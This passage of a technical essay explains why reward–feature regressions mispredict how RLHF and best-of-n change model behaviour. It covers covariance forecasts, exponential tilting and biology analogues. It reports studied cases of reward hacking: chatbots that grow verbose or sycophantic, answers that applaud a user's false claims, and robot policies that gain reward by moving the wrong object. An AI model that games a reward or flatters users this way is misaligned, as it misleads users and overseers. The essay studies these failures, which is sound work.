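# Why reward–feature regressions fitted on ordinary outputs mispredict what optimisation does to behaviour

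## What a reward–feature regression is and what people ask it to predict

A reward–feature regression relates the scores given to a language model's outputs to measurable properties of those outputs, such as their length or whether they agree with the user. Developers use such scores to train chatbots, adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Fitting the regression takes far less compute than training the model, which makes it an attractive way to predict what training will do.

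A developer may want to know whether training a chatbot against a reward model will make the chatbot more long-winded, confident or flattering. A reward model is a second network that has learned to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. All three changes have happened before. *Over Optimization*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful as an example of training too hard against a reward model. It also describes the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the chatbot applauded a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

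Training a model to see what a reward change does is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* that one run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, and that teams therefore test most changes to a reward model on short runs or not at all. *PoEM* (2026) proposes combining policies already trained on other rewards to approximate the policy that a new reward would produce, partly as a way to preview a candidate reward before starting a run.

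A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and the base policy is the policy before the optimisation in question (here, today's chatbot). The reward is the score that the optimisation is meant to raise. It may come from a reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or a program that runs tests. A feature is a measurable property of an output, such as its length. For confidence, the developer could count cautious phrases per hundred words. For flattery, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly an answer endorses the stance that the prompt conveys, and calls this sycophancy when that stance is false.

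Best-of-n, the simplest way to push outputs towards higher reward, draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning does change the model. For example, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) draws a group of outputs to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average outputs more probable. KL divergence measures how far the resulting policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy. It is measured in nats and is zero if the two policies are identical. Many training set-ups penalise this distance by maximising average reward minus KL/λ, where a larger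 λ, the tilt strength, puts more weight on reward relative to KL.

### The fit, and why it compares answers to the same prompt

The developer samples several answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the base policy, scores them, measures the features and fits

r(x, y) = a(x) + b₁f₁(x, y) + … + b_K f_K(x, y) + e(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, the f's are the features, and e is the residual, the part of the reward that the features leave unexplained. Each coefficient b is the change in fitted reward per unit of its feature with the other listed features held fixed. The term a(x) is a separate constant for every prompt. Fitting it amounts to centring: from each score and each feature, subtract the average over the answers to the same prompt, then regress what is left.

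Centring matters because a policy never chooses between prompts. Suppose every answer to one prompt gained five points. Best-of-n would still pick the same answer, and GRPO would subtract the five points along with the group average. Under the objective with the KL penalty, every policy would gain the same five points on that prompt, so the optimal policy would not change. A regression meant to predict the effects of training should therefore ignore such shifts.

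A small invented example shows how they can reverse the sign of a slope. A factual question draws answers of 40 and 80 words, which score 1.0 and 0.8. A request for an essay draws answers of 400 and 440 words, which score 3.0 and 2.8. A regression on all four answers gives a slope of about +0.005 per word, because the essays are longer and happen to score higher. Comparing answers to the same prompt gives a slope of −0.005 per word. Training uses only the same-prompt comparison, so it would shorten the answers to both prompts.

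### Two published regressions

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, wanted to know what a reward model had picked up from its training data. Their sample was a public dataset from Anthropic, hh-rlhf, which holds 160,800 pairs of dialogues. In each pair a human labeller had preferred one final answer to the other. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue on 19 features: two "target" features that the dataset exists to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, that a reward model might pick up by accident. They then regressed the scores of an open-source reward model from OpenAssistant on these labels, with a constant for each prompt. They did so twice, for a version that had trained only on other datasets and for a version that had trained on hh-rlhf as well. An appendix to the 2024 preprint of *SEAL* lists fifteen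 coefficients, of which these are the most telling:

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient before training on hh-rlhf | Coefficient after | Share of preferred / rejected answers with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 | 94% / 90% |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 | 78% / 70% |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 | 32% / 27% |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 | 5% / 5% |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 | 96% / 94% |
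| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 | 87% / 80% |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 | 0.6% / 1.2% |

Scores from the later version run from −8.5 to 6.2, so a two-point effect for harmlessness is large. I trust some rows more than others, for reasons given in the same work.

When the team had two smaller open models relabel 1% of the data, the labels for harmlessness and coherence largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but those for sentiment and eloquence hardly matched in some comparisons. The 0.81 for eloquence is therefore a coefficient on GPT-4 Turbo's label for eloquence. In 73% of the pairs, both answers had the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the regression includes a constant for each prompt, these pairs carry no information about those two coefficients, which are estimated from the remaining 27%.

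Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, ran their regression for a different purpose. They had trained eleven chat models with GRPO in three simulated settings: a therapy chatbot, a general chatbot that gives advice on risky behaviour, and political questions. The reward came from a language model that predicted how satisfied the user would be. Some simulated users wanted encouragement in a harmful plan or agreement with their politics, and the regression was used to test whether answers to these users were rewarded simply for being harmful.

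They took 15,636 such answers and regressed the reward on a harmfulness score from a separate judge. Then they added nine text features, among them cautious phrases, refusals, referrals to a professional, questions to the user and length. R², the share of the variance in reward that a fit accounts for, changed as follows:

| Setting | Harmfulness score alone | With text features |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on risky behaviour | 0.29 | 0.48 |
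| Therapy chatbot | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Political questions | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Cautious phrases and refusals went with lower reward in all three settings. Questions to the user went with higher reward in the therapy and advice settings. The team was surprised that contrastive words such as "however" went with higher reward on political questions, since these users wanted agreement. When they read the answers, they found that many first stated the opposing view and then explained why the user's own view was right. A reader who saw only the coefficient might have mistaken this rhetorical device for balance.

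Neither sample is what the developer in the opening example needs. Revel and colleagues used a stored dataset, whose answers may differ a good deal from those of a chatbot someone is about to train. Eshuijs and colleagues pooled the answers of eleven policies and standardised the variables within each setting, but they do not describe centring by prompt, so differences between prompts and between models can enter their coefficients. They acknowledge that the coefficients describe "what was rewarded among the responses our models generated", and the weak link between harm and reward in the therapy setting may only mean that the models produced few harmful answers there.

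### Three questions for one coefficient

People use a coefficient such as the developer's b for length to answer at least three questions, and the answers can differ in size and even in sign.

The regression estimates how each feature is associated with reward in this sample when the other listed features are held fixed. Holding them fixed matters a great deal for coherence, which has a coefficient of −0.38. That coefficient compares coherent with incoherent answers that have the same labels for helpfulness, eloquence, honesty and the rest. Presumably few answers are helpful, eloquent and incoherent at once, so the comparison relies on unusual cases. Human labellers preferred coherent answers overall, and the negative coefficient does not show that training on this reward would make a chatbot ramble.

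People use the regression to predict how the reward would change if somebody intervened on one feature and left everything else the same. A developer who plans to subtract a length coefficient from the reward is relying on such a prediction. Longer answers may score higher because they contain more correct steps, in which case padding would not raise the score. Wang and colleagues measure the effect of the intervention directly, for features that they can delete cleanly, and call it the feature's counterfactual price. When they strip the headers and bold type from an answer, keep every other character, and score it again, the score falls by 0.17 standard deviations on average.

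Flattery and confidence are harder to delete. Revel and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a language model rewrote 1% of their dataset after being told to change only vocabulary and grammar. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the stylistic features they tracked, only shifts in sentiment were significantly linked to the new disagreements, with 12 to 13% higher odds. So the reward responds to tone, but a rewrite that changes the tone may change other things too, and the test cannot fully separate their effects.

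The developer wanted to know how far training will move the feature, which depends on the base policy as well as on the reward. Breaking privacy has one of the largest coefficients in the first table, −1.10, yet only about 1% of the answers do it. If a base policy broke privacy that rarely, training could lower the rate by at most one percentage point. It is just as common for a feature that adds no reward itself to grow because it tends to appear in the same answers as something that adds a lot. Shapira and colleagues prove that for weak optimisation the relevant quantity is the covariance of the feature with the reward under the base policy. This covariance differs from both the feature's coefficient and its counterfactual effect on the reward.

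### What counts as a misprediction

A forecast can get the direction of a change wrong, as when the developer expects shorter answers and gets longer ones. It can also get the size wrong, as when answers lengthen by three times as much as expected. Or it can be right about the listed features but miss a change in something that nobody listed.

Wang and colleagues score the first two kinds of failure separately. For signs, they count only forecasts that have the same sign for all six starting policies, so that near-zero forecasts don't count as hits or misses. For size, they report an explained share, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's squared error to the squared size of the observed changes. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of no change scores 0. In their main test, they fit the overall scale of each feature's forecast to the outcomes, so a high share means that the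 forecast got the relative sizes right. Predicting absolute sizes is a harder test because the scale must be fixed beforehand.

Both scores miss failures of the third kind unless someone measures the extra variable. In the same experiments, the team changed how much reward a reward model gave for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Two of the eight altered versions rewarded summaries more and headers less. After 200 steps of training against these versions, 48% of answers in one case and 30% in the other reached the 1,024-token limit, compared with 2 to 3% under the unaltered reward model. Length was not one of the four features whose reward the team had set out to change.

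A forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the change it predicts is welcome. If the regression predicts more flattery and the trained chatbot flatters more, the forecast was right, and the developer has a reason to fix the reward before the next run.

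## How to turn the fit into a forecast, and when the forecast is exact

To predict how far training will move a feature, the developer needs a model of what optimisation does to the base policy. The usual, idealised model ignores the network's shared parameters and assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. The best policy then has a short formula, which a few lines of algebra turn into a forecast.

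### The policy that ideal training would produce

Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the base policy gives answer y to prompt x. For each prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ π₀)/λ

where E_π is the average over the answers of π. The maximiser is

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the base policy's average of exp(λr), which makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call π_λ an exponential tilt of π₀.

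Shapira and colleagues prove this by taking logarithms of the formula, which gives λr = log(π_λ/π₀) + log Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective shows that any candidate policy π scores

(log Z)/λ − KL(π ‖ π_λ)/λ

The candidate appears only in the second term. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical, so π_λ scores higher than every other policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the same proof and uses the second term to measure how far any other policy falls short of π_λ.

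If two answers' rewards differ by one point, the tilt multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e (about 2.7) at λ = 1 and by about 55 at λ = 4. Doubling every reward and halving λ gives the same policy, so a value of λ can be interpreted only if the units of the reward are known.

One can also approximate the tilted policy without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a procedure that draws 8,192 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and weights each in proportion to exp(λr). Weighted averages over these responses then estimate averages under the optimised policy. Reinforcement learning also only approximates the tilted policy. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, should do so if the run gets close to convergence and the network is flexible enough.

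### From the tilt to a covariance

The average of a feature f under the tilted policy is the base average of f·exp(λr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base average of f, and remembering that Z is itself the base average of exp(λr), leaves

drift of f = Cov₀(f, exp(λr)) / E₀[exp(λr)]

where the subscript 0 marks averages over the base policy's answers to one prompt. This is Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues. It holds for every λ and every bounded feature, and length is bounded if the answers have a token limit. A feature rises exactly when it goes together with exp(λr) among the outputs that the base policy already produces.

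When λ is small, exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr. The identity then reduces to the first-order forecast:

drift of f ≈ λ · Cov₀(f, r)

The error grows with λ². For a set of prompts, the developer computes the covariance within each prompt and averages the results. Theorem 2 in the same work guarantees that if this average is positive, the feature rises for every λ up to some limit λ₀. The theorem doesn't specify the size of λ₀, so the sign of the forecast is guaranteed for weak optimisation but not for a full training run.

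A lemma in their appendix shows that, at any λ, the rate at which the feature changes as λ increases is the covariance of f and r under π_λ, the policy reached so far. The first-order forecast uses the starting covariance throughout, as if the rate stayed constant.

To forecast absolute sizes, the developer also needs a value for λ, which many training runs don't have. If the tilt is weak, the tilted policy's KL divergence from the base policy is about λ²/2 times the within-prompt variance of the reward. With rewards standardised within each prompt, a run expected to end 2 nats from the base policy therefore has a λ of about 2. This assumes that the run follows the tilt. If part of its KL came from changes that don't increase the reward, the effective λ would be smaller. The relative sizes of the drifts don't depend on λ at first order, so they are safer to predict.

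Best-of-n has an identity of its own. Let U be the reward quantile of an answer, meaning the share of base answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer wins if the other n − 1 draws all score no higher, which happens with probability U^(n−1), and any of the n draws may be the winner. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by n·U^(n−1), and

drift of f = n · Cov₀(f, U^(n−1))

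With n = 1 the drift is zero, and with n = 2 it is twice the covariance of the feature with the quantile. Shapira and colleagues point out that this formula describes best-of-n exactly, whereas the tilt describes only an ideal limit of training. Their proof assumes that no two answers tie for the highest reward. A program that scores code 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails often produces ties, and the result then depends on how the selection breaks them.

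Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, so stretching the top of the reward scale doesn't change which one it picks. If the best answer to some prompt scored 50 instead of 5, best-of-n would pick it just as often, but the tilt would give it much more probability. If a developer plans to use only best-of-n with a small n, regressing the reward's quantile on the features makes more sense than regressing the raw reward on them.

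### Why the forecast is Σb rather than b

The regression gives coefficients, and the forecast needs covariances. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, computed within prompts and averaged. Putting the fitted equation into the covariance of feature j with reward gives

Cov(f_j, r) = Σ_j1 b₁ + Σ_j2 b₂ + … + Σ_jK b_K + Cov(f_j, e)

Ordinary least squares makes the residual e uncorrelated with every listed feature in the sample, so the last term is zero and the first-order forecast for all the features together is λΣb. The coefficients b are proportional to this forecast only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

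Suppose the developer standardises length L and confidence C, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 among answers to the same prompt, and finds that they have a correlation of 0.6. The fit gives r = L + 0.2C. The drifts per unit λ are as follows:

| Feature | Coefficient | Part of drift from its own coefficient | Part from the other feature | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 1.12 |
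| Confidence | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 | 0.80 |

Length moves only 1.4 times as far as confidence, not five times as far as the coefficients would suggest if read as a forecast. Three quarters of the rise in confidence occurs because longer answers earn more reward and, from this base policy, also tend to sound more confident. A feature can even move in the opposite direction to the sign of its coefficient. If the fit had been r = L − 0.2C, confidence would still have risen by 0.40 per unit λ.

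Regressing the reward on confidence alone gives a slope of 0.80. This is exactly the right number for predicting drift to first order, because the simple slope equals the covariance when a feature has variance 1. But if the 0.2 in the fuller regression is the true effect, 0.80 is four times too high as an estimate of how much the reward changes when somebody rewrites an answer to sound more confident without making it longer. The individual coefficients of the simpler regression are therefore better for forecasting training, but worse for describing what the reward responds to.

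In fact the forecast for confidence doesn't depend on which other features the developer lists. Fits on confidence alone, on confidence and length, or on nineteen features all give 0.80 after multiplication by the matching Σ, because each product equals the same covariance. This raises the question of why anyone would fit a multiple regression at all, when computing the covariance directly is easier. The main reason is that it splits a drift into parts, as the table does, and a developer who wants to prevent the rise in confidence needs to know that most of it comes from length. (The rule also needs ordinary least squares. Ridge and lasso regression shrink the coefficients and leave a residual that is still correlated with the features, so with those methods the direct covariance is the safer choice.)

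### The same algebra in evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biologists worked this out for animals and plants decades earlier, and Rogers (2023) gives a compact derivation in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*. Selection multiplies the frequency of each trait value by its relative fitness, which is the chance of surviving to reproduce divided by the population's average chance. The average trait value among the survivors therefore equals the average before selection plus the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, a result that Rogers credits to George Price. Replacing relative fitness with exp(λr)/E₀[exp(λr)] gives the exact identity for the tilted policy.

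Before the 1980s, field biologists mostly estimated selection one trait at a time. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, proposed regressing relative fitness on several traits together. The vector of partial regression coefficients, called the selection gradient (β), separates direct selection on a trait from the effects of selection on correlated traits. One of their two examples used bugs that Arnold had collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, the standardised gradients ranged from −0.74 for wing length to +0.58 for the thorax. Yet the survivors' thoraxes were no larger on average, because bugs with a large thorax tended to have long wings, which were a disadvantage.

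To get from selection to evolution, biologists use the response equation

Δz = Gβ

where Δz is the change in average traits from one generation to the next and G is the additive genetic covariance matrix, which covers only the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. It has the same form as Σb. The tilted policy passes on everything that selection changed, so the full covariance matrix Σ takes the place of G.

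Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Multivariate Responses to Selection*, compare two ways of predicting evolution. The first uses selection gradients, which are sensitive to leaving out a correlated trait because the remaining traits pick up its effect. The second uses the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness, which already includes the effects of every correlated trait, measured or not, but can't show which trait selection acts on. They recommend estimating both from one model.

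Their example is a morning glory. They grew 50 inbred lines in a field, with 12 plants per line. The gradient for a plant's final size was almost zero, at about 0.00006 per leaf, but the covariance predicted that final size would fall by 8.6 leaves in a generation, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 20.9. Selection favoured early flowering, with a gradient of about −0.099 per day, and the lines that flowered early also tended to be small. Multiplying that gradient by the genetic covariance of 88.4 between flowering time and final size gives −8.7, which accounts for the whole predicted loss. Final size plays the same role as confidence in the developer's example, but its own coefficient is even smaller.

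Omitted traits can spoil a biologist's forecast even though Σb always equals the covariance, because β often comes from a regression on the measured bodies of individuals, while G comes from comparing relatives, and a missing trait may affect the two differently. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* describes a likely case. The gradient and the genetic covariance appeared to give different forecasts for female body size, and the estimated probability that the gradient was biased was 94%, which would suggest unmeasured traits or environmental factors. The sample was small, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

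A developer has the same problem if they take coefficients from one set of answers and Σ from another. The coefficients in *SEAL*, for example, come from a stored dataset. Multiplying them by the feature covariances of a new chatbot's answers would give the right covariance with reward only if the unlisted properties were related to the listed ones in the same way in both sets, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

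Biologists can sometimes avoid omitting traits. In *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, Walling, Morrissey and colleagues (2014) studied survival to breeding age, age at first reproduction, adult lifespan and yearly breeding success in wild red deer on the Isle of Rum. They argue that these traits together determine fitness completely. I doubt that anyone could list all the relevant features for a reward model, because it takes the whole text as input and its score may depend on any property of that text.

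Adding features to the regression can also hide changes that training will cause. Morrissey, writing on path analysis in quantitative genetics, considers an animal whose body shape affects its fitness only through its performance, such as how fast it runs. The gradient for shape is zero if the regression includes performance and nonzero if it doesn't, and both values are correct. Likewise, if longer answers score higher only because they contain more correct steps, the coefficient for length will be zero once the developer adds the number of correct steps as a feature, but training will still lengthen the answers.

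### When the forecast is exact at every λ

The linear forecast has no error at all if the features have a joint Gaussian distribution among the base policy's answers to a prompt and the reward is a linear function of them. Let μ be the vector of feature averages. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is −½(f − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(f − μ) plus a constant, and the tilt adds λbᵀf. Completing the square turns the sum into

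−½(f − μ − λΣb)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ − λΣb) + constant

This is again the logarithm of a Gaussian density with covariance Σ, with its mean shifted by λΣb. The covariance of each feature with reward never changes, so holding it fixed introduces no error into the forecast. *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients for log‐linear models* (Morrissey and Goudie, 2022) derives a more general version for fitness functions whose logarithm contains squares and products of the traits. Without those terms, its formulas reduce to this one.

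If the unexplained part of the reward is jointly Gaussian with the features, the forecast for the listed features stays exact even when the regression omits something important. The unexplained part is uncorrelated with the features by construction, and uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent.

In the developer's example, λ = 1 raises length by 1.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.80, at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats. Best-of-n raises them in the same ratio, because each feature's expected value is linear in the reward when the variables are Gaussian. The best of four draws has a reward on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, which raises length by 1.02 standard deviations and confidence by 0.73.

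At λ = 3, the forecast puts average length 3.36 standard deviations above the base policy's mean, at 5.76 nats. The base policy would exceed that length about once in 2,600 draws, so a few dozen samples per prompt can't confirm that the features are still Gaussian and the reward still linear that far out. Real features can't be exactly Gaussian anyway. Length, for example, is never negative, and its distribution usually has a long right tail. The exact case is mainly useful as a reference point, because it shows that a strong tilt doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong and that the error has to come from the shape of the distribution or of the reward.

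### Where the straight line runs out for a yes/no feature

Whether an answer agrees with a user's false claim is a yes-or-no feature, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers to a prompt agree, these answers score 0.5 higher on average than the others, and scores are distributed the same way around both averages.

For a yes/no feature with prevalence p, the covariance with reward is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two average rewards. Here it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, so the linear forecast adds 4.5 percentage points per unit λ. (The difference in question is the raw one between the two groups of answers, and not a coefficient from a regression that holds other features fixed.)

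For the exact result, Shapira and colleagues compare the average of exp(λr) in the two groups. The tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of these averages. Because the scores scatter equally, the scatter contributes the same factor to both groups and cancels, which leaves a ratio of exp(0.5λ). The odds start at 1 to 9, and the prevalence develops as follows:

| λ | Exact prevalence | Linear forecast |
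|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 28.0% |
| 8 | 85.8% | 46.0% |

At λ = 1 the forecast is only one percentage point too low. At λ = 4 it predicts a rise of 18 points, but the true rise is 35. The error grows because p(1 − p) increases as agreement becomes more common, even though the difference in reward stays the same. By λ = 4, each further unit of λ adds more than 12 points instead of 4.5. Above a prevalence of 50%, the growth slows again. For a feature that starts at 90%, with the same difference in reward, the linear forecast at λ = 4 is 108%, which is impossible, while the exact result is 98.5%.

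The factor p(1 − p) also explains why a biased reward may have little effect. Shapira and colleagues observe that if the base policy almost never agrees with a false claim, optimisation has little to amplify, however much the reward favours agreement. This holds only for weak optimisation, because the exponential can eventually make a rare answer common.

A simple fix is to forecast the log odds of agreement, which rise by exactly 0.5 per unit λ in this example. The developer has to do this separately for each prompt and then average the prevalences. Suppose the 10% comes from two equally common kinds of prompt, one where the base policy agrees 20% of the time and one where it never does. At λ = 4 the prevalence reaches 64.9% on the first kind and stays at zero on the second, so the average is 32.4% rather than the 45.1% forecast from the pooled 10%. The fix also assumes that scores are equally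 scattered among agreeing and other answers. If the scores of agreeing answers had a longer upper tail, agreement would rise more than the difference in average scores suggests.

### What the forecast assumes

The forecast λΣb assumes that each feature's covariance with reward stays what it was under the base policy. The yes/no example breaks this assumption with an ordinary reward. The covariance can also change because the reward is nonlinear, as when the first hundred extra words add more reward than the next hundred, or because features that the base policy almost always produces together start to appear separately during training.

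The derivation also assumes that optimisation only reweights the answers the base policy already gives. Under the tilt, an answer with zero probability stays at zero, and two answers with the same reward keep their relative odds. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee either property. The network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that makes answers to medical questions more confident may do the same to answers about cooking, even if confidence doesn't increase the reward there.

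Finally, the forecast assumes that the developer's sample and list of features contain everything that matters. A sample of a hundred answers to a prompt will usually miss an answer that the base policy gives once in ten thousand times, whatever its reward. The forecast also omits any feature that nobody measured. If the developer had recorded only confidence, the regression would have correctly predicted confidence's first-order drift of 0.80 but would not have shown that length would move by 1.12.

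## How well forecasts from the starting policy have done

No real training run meets all the assumptions behind λΣb, so the only way to judge the forecast is to compare it with finished runs. Several teams have done this for chatbots and robots. Their forecasts mostly got the direction of change right but were less accurate about its size and speed.

Wang and colleagues tested the within-prompt covariance most directly. They edited a reward model, computed each feature's covariance with the change in reward, and then trained. In 20 cases the forecast had the same sign for every starting policy, and in all 20 the feature moved in that direction. The forecast explained 82% of the standardised change when its scale was fitted to the outcomes. The team then froze the scale and forecast the effects of real reward-model upgrades, and the forecast still explained 66%. The second figure is more impressive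 because nothing in the forecast was fitted to the new runs.

They also used the covariance to rank the edits by how much each would widen the gap between the training reward and a "gold" reward from stronger judges. The ranking was nearly perfect over the first 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the order of the experimental edits had reversed under both GRPO and a second training algorithm, although the real upgrades kept their order. So a forecast can be right about which features will grow but wrong, later in the same run, about which edit does the most damage.

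### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested only one behaviour, and only whether the forecast had the right sign. They used factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, either by suggesting it ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or by challenging the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

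On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The team then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-n with a different chatbot. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. The sign measured on answers that one model wrote on request therefore predicted how selection would change agreement in another model's ordinary answers, which is useful for a developer who can't collect enough natural examples of flattery.

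However, best-of-n changes no weights, so this test can't reveal anything that goes wrong in training. The effect of best-of-n follows exactly from how the reward ranks the answers. Apart from sampling noise, the forecast could fail only if the answers produced under instruction were unrepresentative, or if one kind of answer scored higher on average but the other kind got the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues also warn that their two instructions may have changed the tone of the answers, so part of the gap may come from the reward favouring encouragement rather than agreement.

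They do compare the chatbot with a version trained with PPO, and the trained version was more sycophantic. But the comparison covers only one checkpoint and gives a single rate for all prompts together. On most prompts the measured gap favoured correction, so counting prompts would have suggested a fall in sycophancy. The theory allows for a rise, since a minority of prompts with large gaps can dominate the average covariance, but the comparison doesn't establish that this happened.

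### Robots that move the wrong object

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same condition with full reinforcement learning. The policies control a simulated robot arm. The main reward model, Robometer, uses eight frames of an attempt to estimate the probability that the robot carried out the instruction.

In one task the robot had to open the middle drawer. Before training it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open, which the team calls a wrong-object failure. Most other attempts achieved little. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all attempts. A weak tilt makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average, so successes and wrong-object failures should both increase.

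Both rose over the five Robometer runs, successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. In five control runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Successes rose by 13.9 points in those runs and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Judged by success rate alone, the Robometer runs would have seemed to go well.

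The team applied the condition to this case after training. They applied it to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward in all, seven of them before training. It correctly predicted growth in wrong-object failures in five combinations and no growth in the other four. The seven advance predictions included ones for a second reward model, Robometer's published training recipe, three arrangements of a stacking task, and a corrected reward on both tasks. The predictions aren't independent, since several share a starting policy, but correct predictions of both growth and no growth are still good evidence for the condition.

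The stacking task best shows what a forecaster needs to know. The task was to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube largely by its position. When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube stood in the second position. The team therefore predicted that training would favour the decoy only if it stood there. In that arrangement, the share of attempts in which the policy stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, that share fell from 18% to zero.

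To get this right, the team compared decoy stacks only with target stacks, rather than with all attempts as in the drawer task. Decoy stacks from the first position averaged about 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts in the swapped arrangement, so the drawer version of the rule would have wrongly predicted growth. The team could choose this comparison before training because they had seen that the two kinds of stack compete for one choice of position.

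In the remaining arrangement, they trained with nearly red and blue decoys together and kept the target in the first position. The ideal tilt treats each colour separately, so it would have predicted that the target's share of stacks would fall when the decoy was nearly red. The team assumed that the policy would learn one position preference for both colours, and that the blue trials would shift this preference towards the target. The target's share rose by 52 points with the nearly red decoy and by 47 with the blue one. Because the two colours shared parameters, the change with the nearly red decoy had the opposite sign to a forecast based on rewards alone. The team could correct for this only because they understood how the policy chose, and a developer who samples answers from a chatbot will rarely understand its policy that well.

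### Sizes, with help from the finished run

Luo and colleagues also tried to predict how much each outcome would change by reweighting 512 of the starting policy's attempts in proportion to exp(λr). They then compared these predictions with the trained policies. In the table below, the "warm start" is a starting policy that had already had some training against learned rewards, and the "verifier" is a small classifier trained on the simulator's success labels. All changes are in percentage points.

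| Starting policy and training reward | Success, predicted / measured | Wrong-object failures, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Robometer | +9.7 / +10.0 | +7.2 / +10.2 |
| Supervised, simulator's measure | +14.3 / +14.5 | −2.5 / +1.9 |
| Warm start, Robometer | +4.1 / +8.4 | +3.9 / +3.8 |
| Warm start, Robometer × verifier | +27.7 / +15.5 | −5.0 / −0.6 |
| Warm start, verifier alone | +33.3 / +15.9 | −5.8 / −1.1 |

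These forecasts rely on a result known only after training, because the team chose λ so that the reweighted attempts showed the same gain in reward as the finished training runs. The table therefore shows only whether the tilt attributes a gain of that size to the right behaviours.

The forecast is reasonably accurate for the two Robometer rows, although the warm start gained twice as many successes as predicted. With the verifier, the forecast is too high. Reweighting old attempts to reach the same score would have required about twice as many extra successes as the runs produced, so the policies must have gained part of their score in some other way. Luo and colleagues point out that fine-tuning creates new behaviour, which reweighting can't represent.

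They got closer agreement in a restricted set-up, where training could only learn which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into a frozen policy. Across 26 settings, predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes. This set-up is close to the ideal case in the mathematics, because training can introduce almost no new behaviour. However, they again took λ from the reward gain that training had reached.

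### How fast a behaviour spreads

Reflection, an AI developer, set the scale using a different run. It used its forecasts while training a language model called Beam, starting from a checkpoint already trained on example answers.

Under GRPO, each sampled output pushes the policy towards itself in proportion to its advantage, the name for its standardised reward within the group. Suppose a share p of the outputs use unnecessary markdown, and that these score g standard deviations higher than the rest. Advantages average zero, so outputs with the markdown have an average advantage of (1 − p)g and the others −pg. Multiplying each by how often it occurs gives a push of p(1 − p)g towards markdown and an equal push away from plain text. The log odds of markdown, L, change by the difference between the two:

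dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · p(1 − p)

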